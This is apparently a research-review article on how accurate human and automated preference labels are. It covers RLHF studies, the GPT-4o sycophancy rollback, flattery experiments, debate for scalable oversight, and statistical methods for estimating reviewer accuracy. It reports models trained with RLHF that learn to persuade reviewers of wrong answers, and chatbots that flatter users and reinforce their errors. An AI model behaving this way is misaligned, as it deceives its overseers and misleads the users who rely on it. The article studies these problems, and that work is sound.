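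Wen and colleagues gave reviewers three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. They did not vary the reviewers' time or skill, so the result is weak evidence about careful specialists with time to check. But many real labels come from people in a hurry, including votes on public sites like Chatbot Arena.

The programming reward is open to a different objection, because a model trained to pass easy tests will naturally pass the easy tests that reviewers write. The set-up therefore almost guarantees some of the effect. The researchers defend the reward as a realistic stand-in for human judgment because its correlation with reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one reviewer's verdicts and another's (0.63) and higher than the correlation between correctness and the verdicts (0.49).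 That defence is reasonable for these ten students, but reviewers who tried large or unusual inputs would have been harder to fool.

The most serious criticism is in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), which examined the code and reran part of the experiment. During training, the software had cut the reading passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the passage, so they had no way to reward the model for being right. In the rerun of the original set-up, the model learned to give the same answer, A or B, about 98% of the time.

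They then fixed these problems for the version based on Chatbot Arena votes by giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, Llama did little better than guess after training. On the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be another explanation for the unreadable programs.

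An earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), includes a reply from the original researchers. They said that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model was meant to imitate reviewers who have no time to check a long article. Some reviewers do work this way, but the published study should have mentioned this reason, and most developers would try to avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer.

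Because of the missing text, *a* in the formula above stayed near 50%, which left persuasion as almost the only way to earn more reward. The original experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward can track the truth, but poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people on questions the model can learn to answer. The rerun doesn't settle that either, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether reviewers found those wrong answers more convincing than before.

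They accept that the general risk is real, and they point out that companies have already run into it when training on users' feedback.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

One such case involved GPT-4o, the default model for many ChatGPT users in early 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out an update on April 25 that made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and described its mistakes a few days after that in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

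OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. The update also changed other things, such as how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell from the company's account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

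The evidence before the release was mixed. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking more about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favorable user results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

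The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it partly used the same kind of rating as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and a test based on those ratings then shows an improvement. The testers had no numbers, but their judgment didn't depend on these ratings.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Someone who clicks thumbs-up right after reading advice hasn't yet seen how it turns out. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and later committed to blocking releases over concerns about model behavior even when A/B tests look good.

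This case is weaker evidence about hired reviewers, who follow written instructions and usually judge answers to other people's questions. A ChatGPT user rates an answer to their own question, which may be about their own conduct.

### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

A model's output can persuade reviewers to give wrong labels when it approves of them and the alternative is disapproval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where most users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the writer's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

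Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

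Tone could have explained the higher ratings, so in one experiment the researchers gave some replies a warm, human style and others a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no significant difference to the quality ratings, which suggests that people were responding to the endorsement itself. But these experiments included no replies that neither approved nor disapproved for comparison.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people AI replies to personal and workplace conflicts. The replies ranged from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to gushing. Participants trusted the AI more and thought it more competent when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive than when they were critical, but both ratings fell as the praise became excessive. The conflicts were invented, however, and participants might have been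 less put off by praise for something they had done themselves.

Heavy flattery didn't earn higher ratings in live conversations with a more recent model either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions about its manner. Two hundred people each discussed three political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions.

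On a five-point scale, participants gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and the ordinary version 4.41. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary version, which was already quite agreeable. In a separate automatic test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

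Together, these experiments suggest that people rate an AI lower when it disagrees with them, but that heavy praise raises ratings little and may lower them. Training on such ratings would then mostly make a model mildly agreeable, which is harder to notice than the gushing praise that made GPT-4o's update notorious.

The instructions in Naveed and Fain's study changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so either could explain the ratings. The accuracy figures come from a different task than the ratings, which were for a discussion about the working week that had no set of correct answers. Naveed and Fain caution that their results don't show people knowingly preferring wrong answers.

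### A true preference or a false judgment?

A person who gives a blunt assistant a low rating may be accurately reporting that they found it less pleasant, and learning that it was right wouldn't necessarily change that. The label becomes misleading when a developer treats it as evidence about the quality of the advice.

Other labels are wrong from the start, even when the reviewer is sincere. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices to improve two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with the user's misconceptions, while the other corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference in ratings,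 though it did detect the difference in performance.

Helpfulness in that task was largely a question of fact, because the programs either improved or didn't. Similarly, some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their side of the story. They may have liked the reply, but they were wrong to think it was impartial.

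Developers can distinguish a preference from a false judgment by asking whether the reviewer would keep the label after learning the relevant facts. Someone who likes a short, gentle answer may still like it after discovering an error, but a student who approved a program because it looked right would change the label after seeing the program fail. A label that the reviewer would change for this reason was a mistaken judgment about quality, and developers should not defend it as a matter of taste.

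### Length, confidence and formatting

It is often harder to tell preference from error when two answers differ in style. A longer answer may contain more useful information, or it may only look more thorough. Headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to read without making it more accurate.

The effect of length depends heavily on which pairs are examined. *BA-DPO* (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, reviewers favored the longer one 73% of the time. They favored answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, over unformatted ones about as often.

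By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Most pairs in its data were close in length, so the average could hide a strong length preference in the few pairs that differed a lot. The effect may also vary between datasets, which is a good reason to check for it in each one.

Automated judges can favor formatting more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the markdown version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Four of five automated judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The human sample is tiny, but a developer who replaces reviewers with such a judge could reward formatting far more than the reviewers would have.

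Wen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reviewers overlooked flaws in answers that sounded assertive. Rewarding confidence is particularly risky because a model can easily add it to any answer. A confident tone is useful to a reader only if the model uses it less often when its answer is likely to be wrong.

*compar:IA* (2026) lists a reply's style, length, formatting and speed as possible influences on how the public votes on the French government's site for comparing chatbots. It treats many of these effects as part of normal human judgment, not as labelling errors, and says that style is difficult to separate from what users really prefer. That is reasonable if the votes are meant to show which chatbot people enjoy using, but they are much weaker evidence about which chatbot is more accurate.

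Preference labels can still reflect quality as well as style. In Yang, Chen and colleagues' *JudgmentBench* (2026), practicing lawyers assessed legal documents that the researchers had generated at three levels of quality. The lawyers' judgments matched the intended order about 67% of the time when they picked the better of two documents, and about 54% of the time when they scored documents against a detailed checklist, which took more than twice as long. The better documents may also have been longer or tidier, which could account for part of the lawyers' success. But a simple comparison can evidently capture differences in quality that a checklist misses.

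### When persuasion helps

Persuasive arguments can also lead people to the right answer, especially if someone is arguing the other side. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Two models that had read the passage argued for opposite answers, and a judge who hadn't read it chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models serving as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one.

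Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. One likely reason is that every false argument faced an opponent with an incentive to expose it. Another is that the debaters could quote from the passage, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. Either check would probably have exposed the false statistics about open-access journals.

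Hearing from an opponent can help judges even when people, rather than software, write the arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time when two people argued for opposite answers, and 74% of the time when they heard from only one person, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

Later tests found narrower benefits. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used models as judges on a wider range of tasks, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. When the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate worked better than asking the judge directly. The results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same information. The paired arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study didn't reliably improve overall accuracy. They were fixed texts, so neither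 side could respond to the other.

Debate therefore seems most useful when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, one of them is defending the right answer, and the judge has some way to check their evidence. If both answers are wrong, a debate can only help the judge choose between two errors. Debate may also help less on questions that depend on scattered research or expert intuition, because a single quotation is less likely to expose a false claim. Even a successful debate format would need new tests after the debaters are trained on judges' verdicts, because that training would reward any winning argument, including one that exploits the judges' weaknesses.

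## How can label accuracy be estimated without an answer key?

In the experiments on persuasion and debate, the researchers already had the right answers, so they could count reviewers' mistakes. A developer who hires reviewers usually doesn't have them, since few people would pay for labels on items that already have answers. The developer can estimate the labels' accuracy by establishing the answers for a small sample of items. Other methods use only the pattern of agreement between reviewers. They are cheaper but depend on assumptions that may be impossible to confirm from the labels alone.

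### Building known-answer checks

The DeepFact researchers hid checks with known answers among ordinary claims. Those answers need to come from something better than another ordinary review, such as running the code in question or giving a specialist a whole day for one item. A developer can also plant an error in a correct output, as those researchers did. Checks should look like everything else in the queue, because a reviewer who spots one may take more care over it.

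If the recorded answer to a check is wrong, accurate reviewers get lower scores, just as accurate models do when a benchmark label is wrong. A tie-breaking vote is a poor source of these answers. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that when a third doctor settles a dispute between two others, a different third doctor might have settled it the other way. They therefore treat the tie-breaker's label as one more opinion.

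They also tested using a majority vote as the answer. Five radiologists labelled each of 500 chest X-rays for several conditions, and three others labelled the same set separately. Where all five agreed, the other three matched their label about 95% of the time. Where the five split three to two, the other three matched the majority label 63% of the time. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time, so a check based on a split vote can barely distinguish a radiologist from someone guessing. But if a developer keeps only the unanimous images, the checks will probably be easier than the ordinary work.

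### How many checks are enough?

If a reviewer's true accuracy is p and the developer uses n randomly chosen checks, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of the time, the measured figure will fall within two standard errors of the true one:

| Number of checks | Margin if true accuracy is 90% | Margin if true accuracy is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12 points | ±20 points |
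| 100 | ±6 points | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±3 points | ±5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. Short tests are especially unreliable for deciding which reviewers to keep. If passing takes eight correct answers on ten yes-or-no checks, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, and a reviewer who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance. With 100 checks and a pass mark of 80, both would almost certainly fail.

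Measuring a group's accuracy takes far fewer checks per person than measuring each member's. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) describes a study of 1,324 newly trained classroom evaluators who were accurate overall but varied considerably as individuals. Each had rated only four ten-minute videos, so some of that variation may have been luck.

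The false approval rate needs a separate calculation, because only wrong outputs can reveal it. If 10 of 100 checks are wrong outputs and a reviewer approves three of them, the estimated false approval rate is 30%, with a margin of about 29 points either way. The solution is to include more wrong outputs than occur in practice, and then adjust the overall figure for the real mix:

overall accuracy = share of right outputs × share of those approved + share of wrong outputs × share of those rejected

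Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct outputs and rejects 70% of wrong ones. The reviewer then scores 80% on checks where half the outputs are correct. If a tenth of the ordinary outputs are wrong, the reviewer's accuracy on those is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 88%.

### When the checks are unlike the real work

Adjusting for the mix of right and wrong outputs doesn't help if the checks are too easy. They often are, because answers are easiest to find for easy items. Suppose 70% of the work is routine and 30% is difficult, and reviewers are right on 95% of the routine items and 60% of the difficult ones. Their overall accuracy is 84.5%, but if all the checks are routine, it will appear to be 95%. Adding more routine checks would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 95%.

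A safer approach is to draw ordinary items at random and put as much work as needed into establishing their answers, though some will remain unsettled. If specialists can settle 90 of 100 items and the reviewer was right on 81 of those, the reviewer's accuracy on the full sample is between 81% and 91%. Reporting that range is more honest than dropping the ten unsettled items and reporting 90%.

Reviewers' standards can also change over a long project. To counter this, the reviewers who labelled student comments for *TeachPro* (2026) rescored a set of standard samples after every 50 comments. Using new samples each time would keep reviewers from repeating their earlier scores from memory.

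### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979, two statisticians showed how to estimate reviewers' error rates with no known answers at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were working on patient records, where an observer may write down the wrong response and the true one is unavailable. The difficulty is circular: knowing who is accurate would help to find the right answers, but measuring accuracy takes right answers. Their method starts with a guess and improves both sides in turn:

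1. Guess the answer to every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each reviewer gives each label when the answer is "yes" and when it is "no". Estimate how common each answer is, too.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item. Reviewers who seem more accurate now count for more.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

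Suppose three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cara, answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cara are each right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. They make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right in any of these cases:

- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%.
- Ana and exactly one of the others are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%.
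- Ben and Cara are right and Ana is wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%.

Overall, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so a developer would do better to use only Ana's labels.

Step 3 gives a better way to combine the labels. If Ana says "yes" and the others say "no", there are two possibilities. Either the answer is "yes" and Ben and Cara are both wrong, or it is "no" and only Ana is wrong. Since the two answers are equally common to begin with,

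P(yes) = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8

Ana's answer is therefore more likely to be right than theirs even when Ben and Cara both disagree with her. It has a 90% chance of being right when one of them agrees with her and a 95% chance when both do. Ben's and Cara's answers never change the final label, but they show where a second look would be most useful. Both disagree with Ana on 18% of items, and those items contain 36% of her mistakes.

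This calculation used the reviewers' true accuracies, which the developer doesn't know at the start. If the developer uses the majority votes as first guesses, Ana matches them 82% of the time, and Ben and Cara each match them 76% of the time. Ben and Cara look much better than they are because each helped to decide the majority. These rates give Ana's "yes" against two "no" votes only a 31% chance of being right. The probability passes 50% on the sixth update, but the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", then needs hundreds more updates to get close to 80%, even with unlimited items.

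The method also needs some reason to believe that the reviewers are mostly better than chance. Reversing every inferred answer would fit the labels equally well, with Ana right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the sensible solution.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

It may seem odd that anyone could learn how accurate reviewers are just by comparing them with each other. In this simple case, ordinary algebra is enough. Two independent reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, their rate of agreement g is

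g = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which can be rearranged as

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 measures how far a reviewer is above chance. It is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. With many labels, the developer would see these rates:

| Pair | Agreement, g | 2g − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 58% | 0.16 |
| Ana and Cara | 58% | 0.16 |
| Ben and Cara | 52% | 0.04 |

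Multiplying Ana's two figures and dividing by the third cancels out Ben and Cara, and leaves the square of Ana's distance above chance:

(2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and Ana's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps for Ben give 0.16 × 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.04, whose square root is 0.2, so Ben's accuracy is 0.6, and so is Cara's.

The method needs a lot of data when some reviewers' accuracy is close to chance, because it then divides by a very small number. With 1,000 items, the 52% agreement rate between Ben and Cara has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If they happened to agree on 54% of items, Ana's estimated accuracy would drop to 78%, and at 51% it would rise above 100%.

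### When reviewers share errors

A more serious problem arises if Ben and Cara tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned the task from the same misleading guide. Suppose each is still right 60% of the time, but now both are right on 50% of items, both are wrong on 30%, and they differ on the remaining 20%. They then agree on 80% of items. Ana's mistakes are still independent of theirs, so she still agrees with each of them on 58%.

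The figure for Ben and Cara rises from 0.04 to 0.6, and the calculation now gives

- for Ana, √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.6) ≈ 0.21, or an accuracy of about 0.60;
- for Ben and for Cara, √(0.16 × 0.6 / 0.16) ≈ 0.77, or an accuracy of about 0.89.

The estimates have almost exactly changed places. A developer who trusted them would follow the two weak reviewers and might dismiss the best one.

The calculation wrongly assumed that reviewers' errors are independent given the right answer. Reviewers agree more often than chance when they can all see the truth, but also when they share a misconception. The calculation counts all of this agreement as evidence of accuracy. Dawid and Skene's basic method makes the same assumption, so running it for longer would not help.

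The labels also contain no sign of the problem, because three accuracies can fit three agreement rates exactly. A fourth reviewer would add three agreement rates but only one unknown accuracy, so the rates might not fit any set of accuracies. But that wouldn't help if all four had learned from the misleading guide. The safeguard that takes the least effort is to test reviewers on a modest number of items with known answers. On 50 such items, Ana would get about 45 right and Ben and Cara about 30 each, which would be hard to reconcile with estimates of 60% for Ana and 89% for Ben and Cara.

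### Agreement isn't a ceiling for models

A model can agree with human reviewers more often than they agree with each other, although many researchers have treated the reviewers' agreement rate as the highest score a model can reach against their labels. For example, two independent reviewers who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions agree on 68% of them. A model that is always right agrees with each reviewer on 80%, because it disagrees with a reviewer only when that reviewer is wrong.

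Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that a model can agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other, even when it learns from their imperfect labels. They simulated two noisy reviewers who each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and trained a simple statistical model on the combined labels. On 100 new items, kappa was 0.16 between the two reviewers but about 0.35 between the model and a reviewer. The reviewers' random errors had largely averaged out in training.

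They then varied how noisy the reviewers were, how much their standards differed, whether the model's own answers were noisy, and how much information the model lacked. The model came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations. Differing standards helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each reviewer than the reviewers were to each other. In all eight exceptions, the reviewers used information that the model didn't have. Richie and colleagues suspect that real models so often fell short of human agreement in the past because they lacked information, which would have made human agreement look like a real ceiling.

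The belief can waste money. One research team built a new word-similarity dataset partly because models had reached the agreement level on the older ones, which the team took to mean that those datasets were no longer useful.

However, passing the agreement level doesn't show that a model is better than people. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a model that outscores a realistic simulation of a human reviewer may have learned the noise in the dataset. By contrast, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a model's accuracy against combined human labels as a lower limit on its true accuracy. That can't hold if the model shares the reviewers' errors, because each shared error raises its measured accuracy.

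### "Super-human" scores against unreliable experts

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studies this problem in scores for the quality of mathematics lessons in American schools. The 63 raters were recruited for their background in mathematics, passed a certification exam, and met every two weeks to keep their standards consistent. Even so, across 13 aspects of teaching, the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.47, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one.

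Hardy trained a group of language models on these scores, using transcripts of the lessons. On all 13 aspects, the models' scores correlated more strongly with a randomly chosen rater's scores than another rater's did. For the quality of the teacher's explanations, the correlation was 0.46 for the models and 0.27 for the human raters. Hardy described these results as "super-human" by the usual standards.

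Hardy then asked how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between teachers rather than the particular lesson, part of the lesson or rater. For explanations, differences between teachers accounted for 15% of the relevant variation in the human scores and none in the models' scores. The models had probably learned speech patterns that tend to accompany high scores but have little to do with how well a teacher explains things. The models did better than the raters on imprecise mathematical language, where differences between teachers accounted for 15% of the relevant variation in the models' scores and 9% in the human scores.

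Hardy looked for bias using a more elaborate method related to Dawid and Skene's. It estimates a hidden true score for each lesson and how harsh and inconsistent each rater is. A fair rater should be equally harsh toward Black and white teachers whose lessons have the same true score. All of Hardy's models were harsher toward Black teachers on the aspect where both people and models had the lowest correlations. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that aspect had the top score, so the models had very few examples of it to learn from.

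These techniques can expose a rater who differs from the rest, but not a bias that all the raters share. Hardy acknowledges that a model trained on the scores would carry over any bias that the raters had on average. After correcting for random error, Hardy also estimated a correlation of 1.0 between human raters, and took this to mean that the average scores of a very large number of experts would converge. A shared bias could still make those averages converge on the wrong score.

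Hardy also estimated that combining one school administrator's ratings of two lessons with ratings from a group of the trained models would assess teachers as dependably as two administrators who each observed five lessons, with 80% fewer administrator observations. Adding ratings from a prompted GPT model would have made the administrator's ratings less reliable. These are projections from existing scores, not results of a trial, and Hardy advises against using any of the models for real decisions yet.

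Labels can be compared with outcomes, such as student learning, rather than with more labels. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that education research relies too heavily on agreement to judge quality and should give more weight to whether labels help improve learning. In a follow-up, *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) reported that models' combined scores aligned with how much students learned. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) tests models against both experts' ratings and students' long-term achievement gains.

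Outside measures have their own errors. Estimates of how much a teacher adds to students' test scores are unstable from year to year and depend on assumptions that rarely hold, according to *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*. But these estimates are unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons as a rater watching a lesson, so when a rating agrees with one, that is better evidence that the rating is accurate than agreement between two raters.

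### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether an automated judge can replace human reviewers. The test needs at least three reviewers and typically 50 to 100 items.

The test sets aside one reviewer at a time, say Ben. For each item, it compares how well the model's label and Ben's label match the labels of everyone else. If Ana and Cara say "safe", the model says "safe" and Ben says "unsafe", the model wins. If the model and Ben give the same label, they tie, and both get credit. The model beats Ben overall if

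share of items where the model wins or ties > share where Ben wins or ties − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of a model, so a slightly worse model can still pass. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled reviewers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. The model passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the reviewers, after a correction for running several comparisons at once. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried could pass with some form of prompt.

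The test shows whether a model agrees with the reviewers as a group, and the group may be wrong. Calderon and colleagues also rank models by the average share of items where they win or tie, and they prove that a model that copies the majority vote earns a perfect score. When Ben and Cara share errors, the majority is right on only 68% of items. A model that copied the majority would still score 100%, while a model that was always right would score 97%, because it would lose on the 3% of items where all three reviewers make the same mistake.

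*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The researchers repeatedly draw a random set of items with three human labels each, replace one label per item with the model's, and measure how agreement changes. The model passes if the researchers can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset pairings when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough.

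One dataset, a collection of small images, also had separate reference labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare whether a model passed the test with how accurate it was. The average reviewer was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging for tasks where reviewers are mostly right and make different mistakes.

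Omar and colleagues say their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the reviewers. Even random labels can pass when reviewers hardly agree, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2 on a scale similar to kappa's. Calderon and colleagues add that a developer could make a model look good by choosing weak reviewers for the comparison, so anyone reporting a pass should say who the reviewers were and how well they agreed.

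### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes a developer doesn't need an accurate label for each item, only a reliable overall figure, such as the share of outputs that are unsafe. An automated judge can label thousands of outputs cheaply but may be biased. Reviewers can label only a few hundred. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine the two, by using the human labels to measure the judge's error and then subtracting it. For an average, the estimate has two parts:

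estimate = average of the judge's labels on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small set

Suppose the judge flags 1,300 of 10,000 outputs as unsafe, or 13%. Reviewers then label another 400 outputs, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge labels those too:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flag | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Reviewers pass | 12 | 348 | 360 |
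| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The reviewers flagged 10% of these outputs and the judge flagged 12%, so the correction is −2 points and the estimate falls from 13% to 11%, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. The 400 human labels alone would have given 10% with a margin of 3 points, and the developer would have needed about 800 to match the combined estimate's precision. Treating the judge's 10,000 labels as correct would have given 13% with a margin of only 0.7 points, but that margin ignores the judge's bias. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that planning a study on that assumption leads researchers to collect too few human labels.

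The method works well here because the judge and the reviewers agree on 96% of the 400 outputs. With an inaccurate judge, the correction would vary so much from sample to sample that the combined estimate could be less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's labels according to how useful they turn out to be. If they are useless, their weight falls to about zero, which leaves the ordinary estimate from the human labels.

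All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct. If the reviewers miss one unsafe output in five and never flag a safe one, an estimate of 11% implies a true rate of about 14%, which is outside the margin of error. The judge's original 13% was closer, so correcting it against the reviewers' labels made it less accurate. Collecting more labels from the same reviewers would make the developer more confident in the estimate without making it more accurate.

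The developer can instead put more effort into each of the 400 labels, for example by giving specialists enough time to establish the answer. This takes much less work than checking all 10,000 outputs as carefully, and the developer can then use the same 400 outputs to test the ordinary reviewers against known answers.

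## What should be recorded besides the label?

Dawid and Skene's method requires knowing which reviewer gave which label, and published datasets often leave that out. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, ran into this problem with SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves. Three dermatologists had judged each of 318 suitable cases, and Dolphin and Knowles wanted to hold out one dermatologist at a time and see whether that doctor or an AI model came closer to the other two. But the public files put all the dermatologists' diagnoses in a single list, without marking where one doctor's answers ended and the next doctor's began.

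Each doctor had listed diagnoses in order of confidence, so Dolphin and Knowles treated every rise in confidence as the start of a new doctor's answers. This gave a usable result for only 78 cases. Those cases were also harder than the other 240, because the doctors had been less confident and had named more conditions. An extra column identifying each doctor as 1, 2 or 3 would have made the other 240 cases usable too.

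### A record for one disputed label

Take the painkiller question again, and suppose that the chatbot states the usual daily maximum for an adult and nothing else. Three reviewers and an automated judge label the answer, and the developer keeps this record:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Is the dose right? | yes, 70% sure | yes, 90% sure | yes for a healthy adult, 95% sure | yes, 99% sure |
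| Does the answer break the policy? | no, 60% sure | no, 80% sure | yes, 90% sure | no, 99% sure |
| Should chatbots answer such questions at all? | yes | no | yes | not asked |
| Reason and evidence | "Agree with the judge" | package leaflet | clinical guideline with a lower limit for liver disease | generated explanation |
| Relevant expertise | none | nurse | hospital pharmacist | model name and version |
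| Time spent | 25 seconds | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Instruction version | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| AI output seen first | judge's verdict | none | none | none |

The record also has a dated log of changes. On 3 March, a majority vote made "safe" the reference label. On 9 March, after Reviewer 3's label arrived, the policy team marked the reference label as disputed.

A simple count gives three votes to one for "safe". But Reviewer 1 had read the judge's verdict and gave no other reason, so Reviewer 1's vote adds little to the judge's. Reviewers 2 and 3 agree about the dose for a healthy adult but disagree about the policy because they used different versions of the instructions. Version 4 requires any answer about doses to mention common exceptions such as liver disease, and version 3 didn't. Each reviewer may have applied their version correctly. The developer has to decide which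 version applies to this answer, and a fifth vote wouldn't help with that.

### What the fields are for

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that an image gets the same label whether 6 of 10 experts see a disease in it or all 10 do. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six skin pathologists reviewed 73 cases to distinguish a skin cancer from a harmless wart. All six agreed on 43 cases, and they split three to three on five. In another four, most of them favored "wart" although the original reference label was "cancer". The final labels alone would give no reason to look at those nine cases again.

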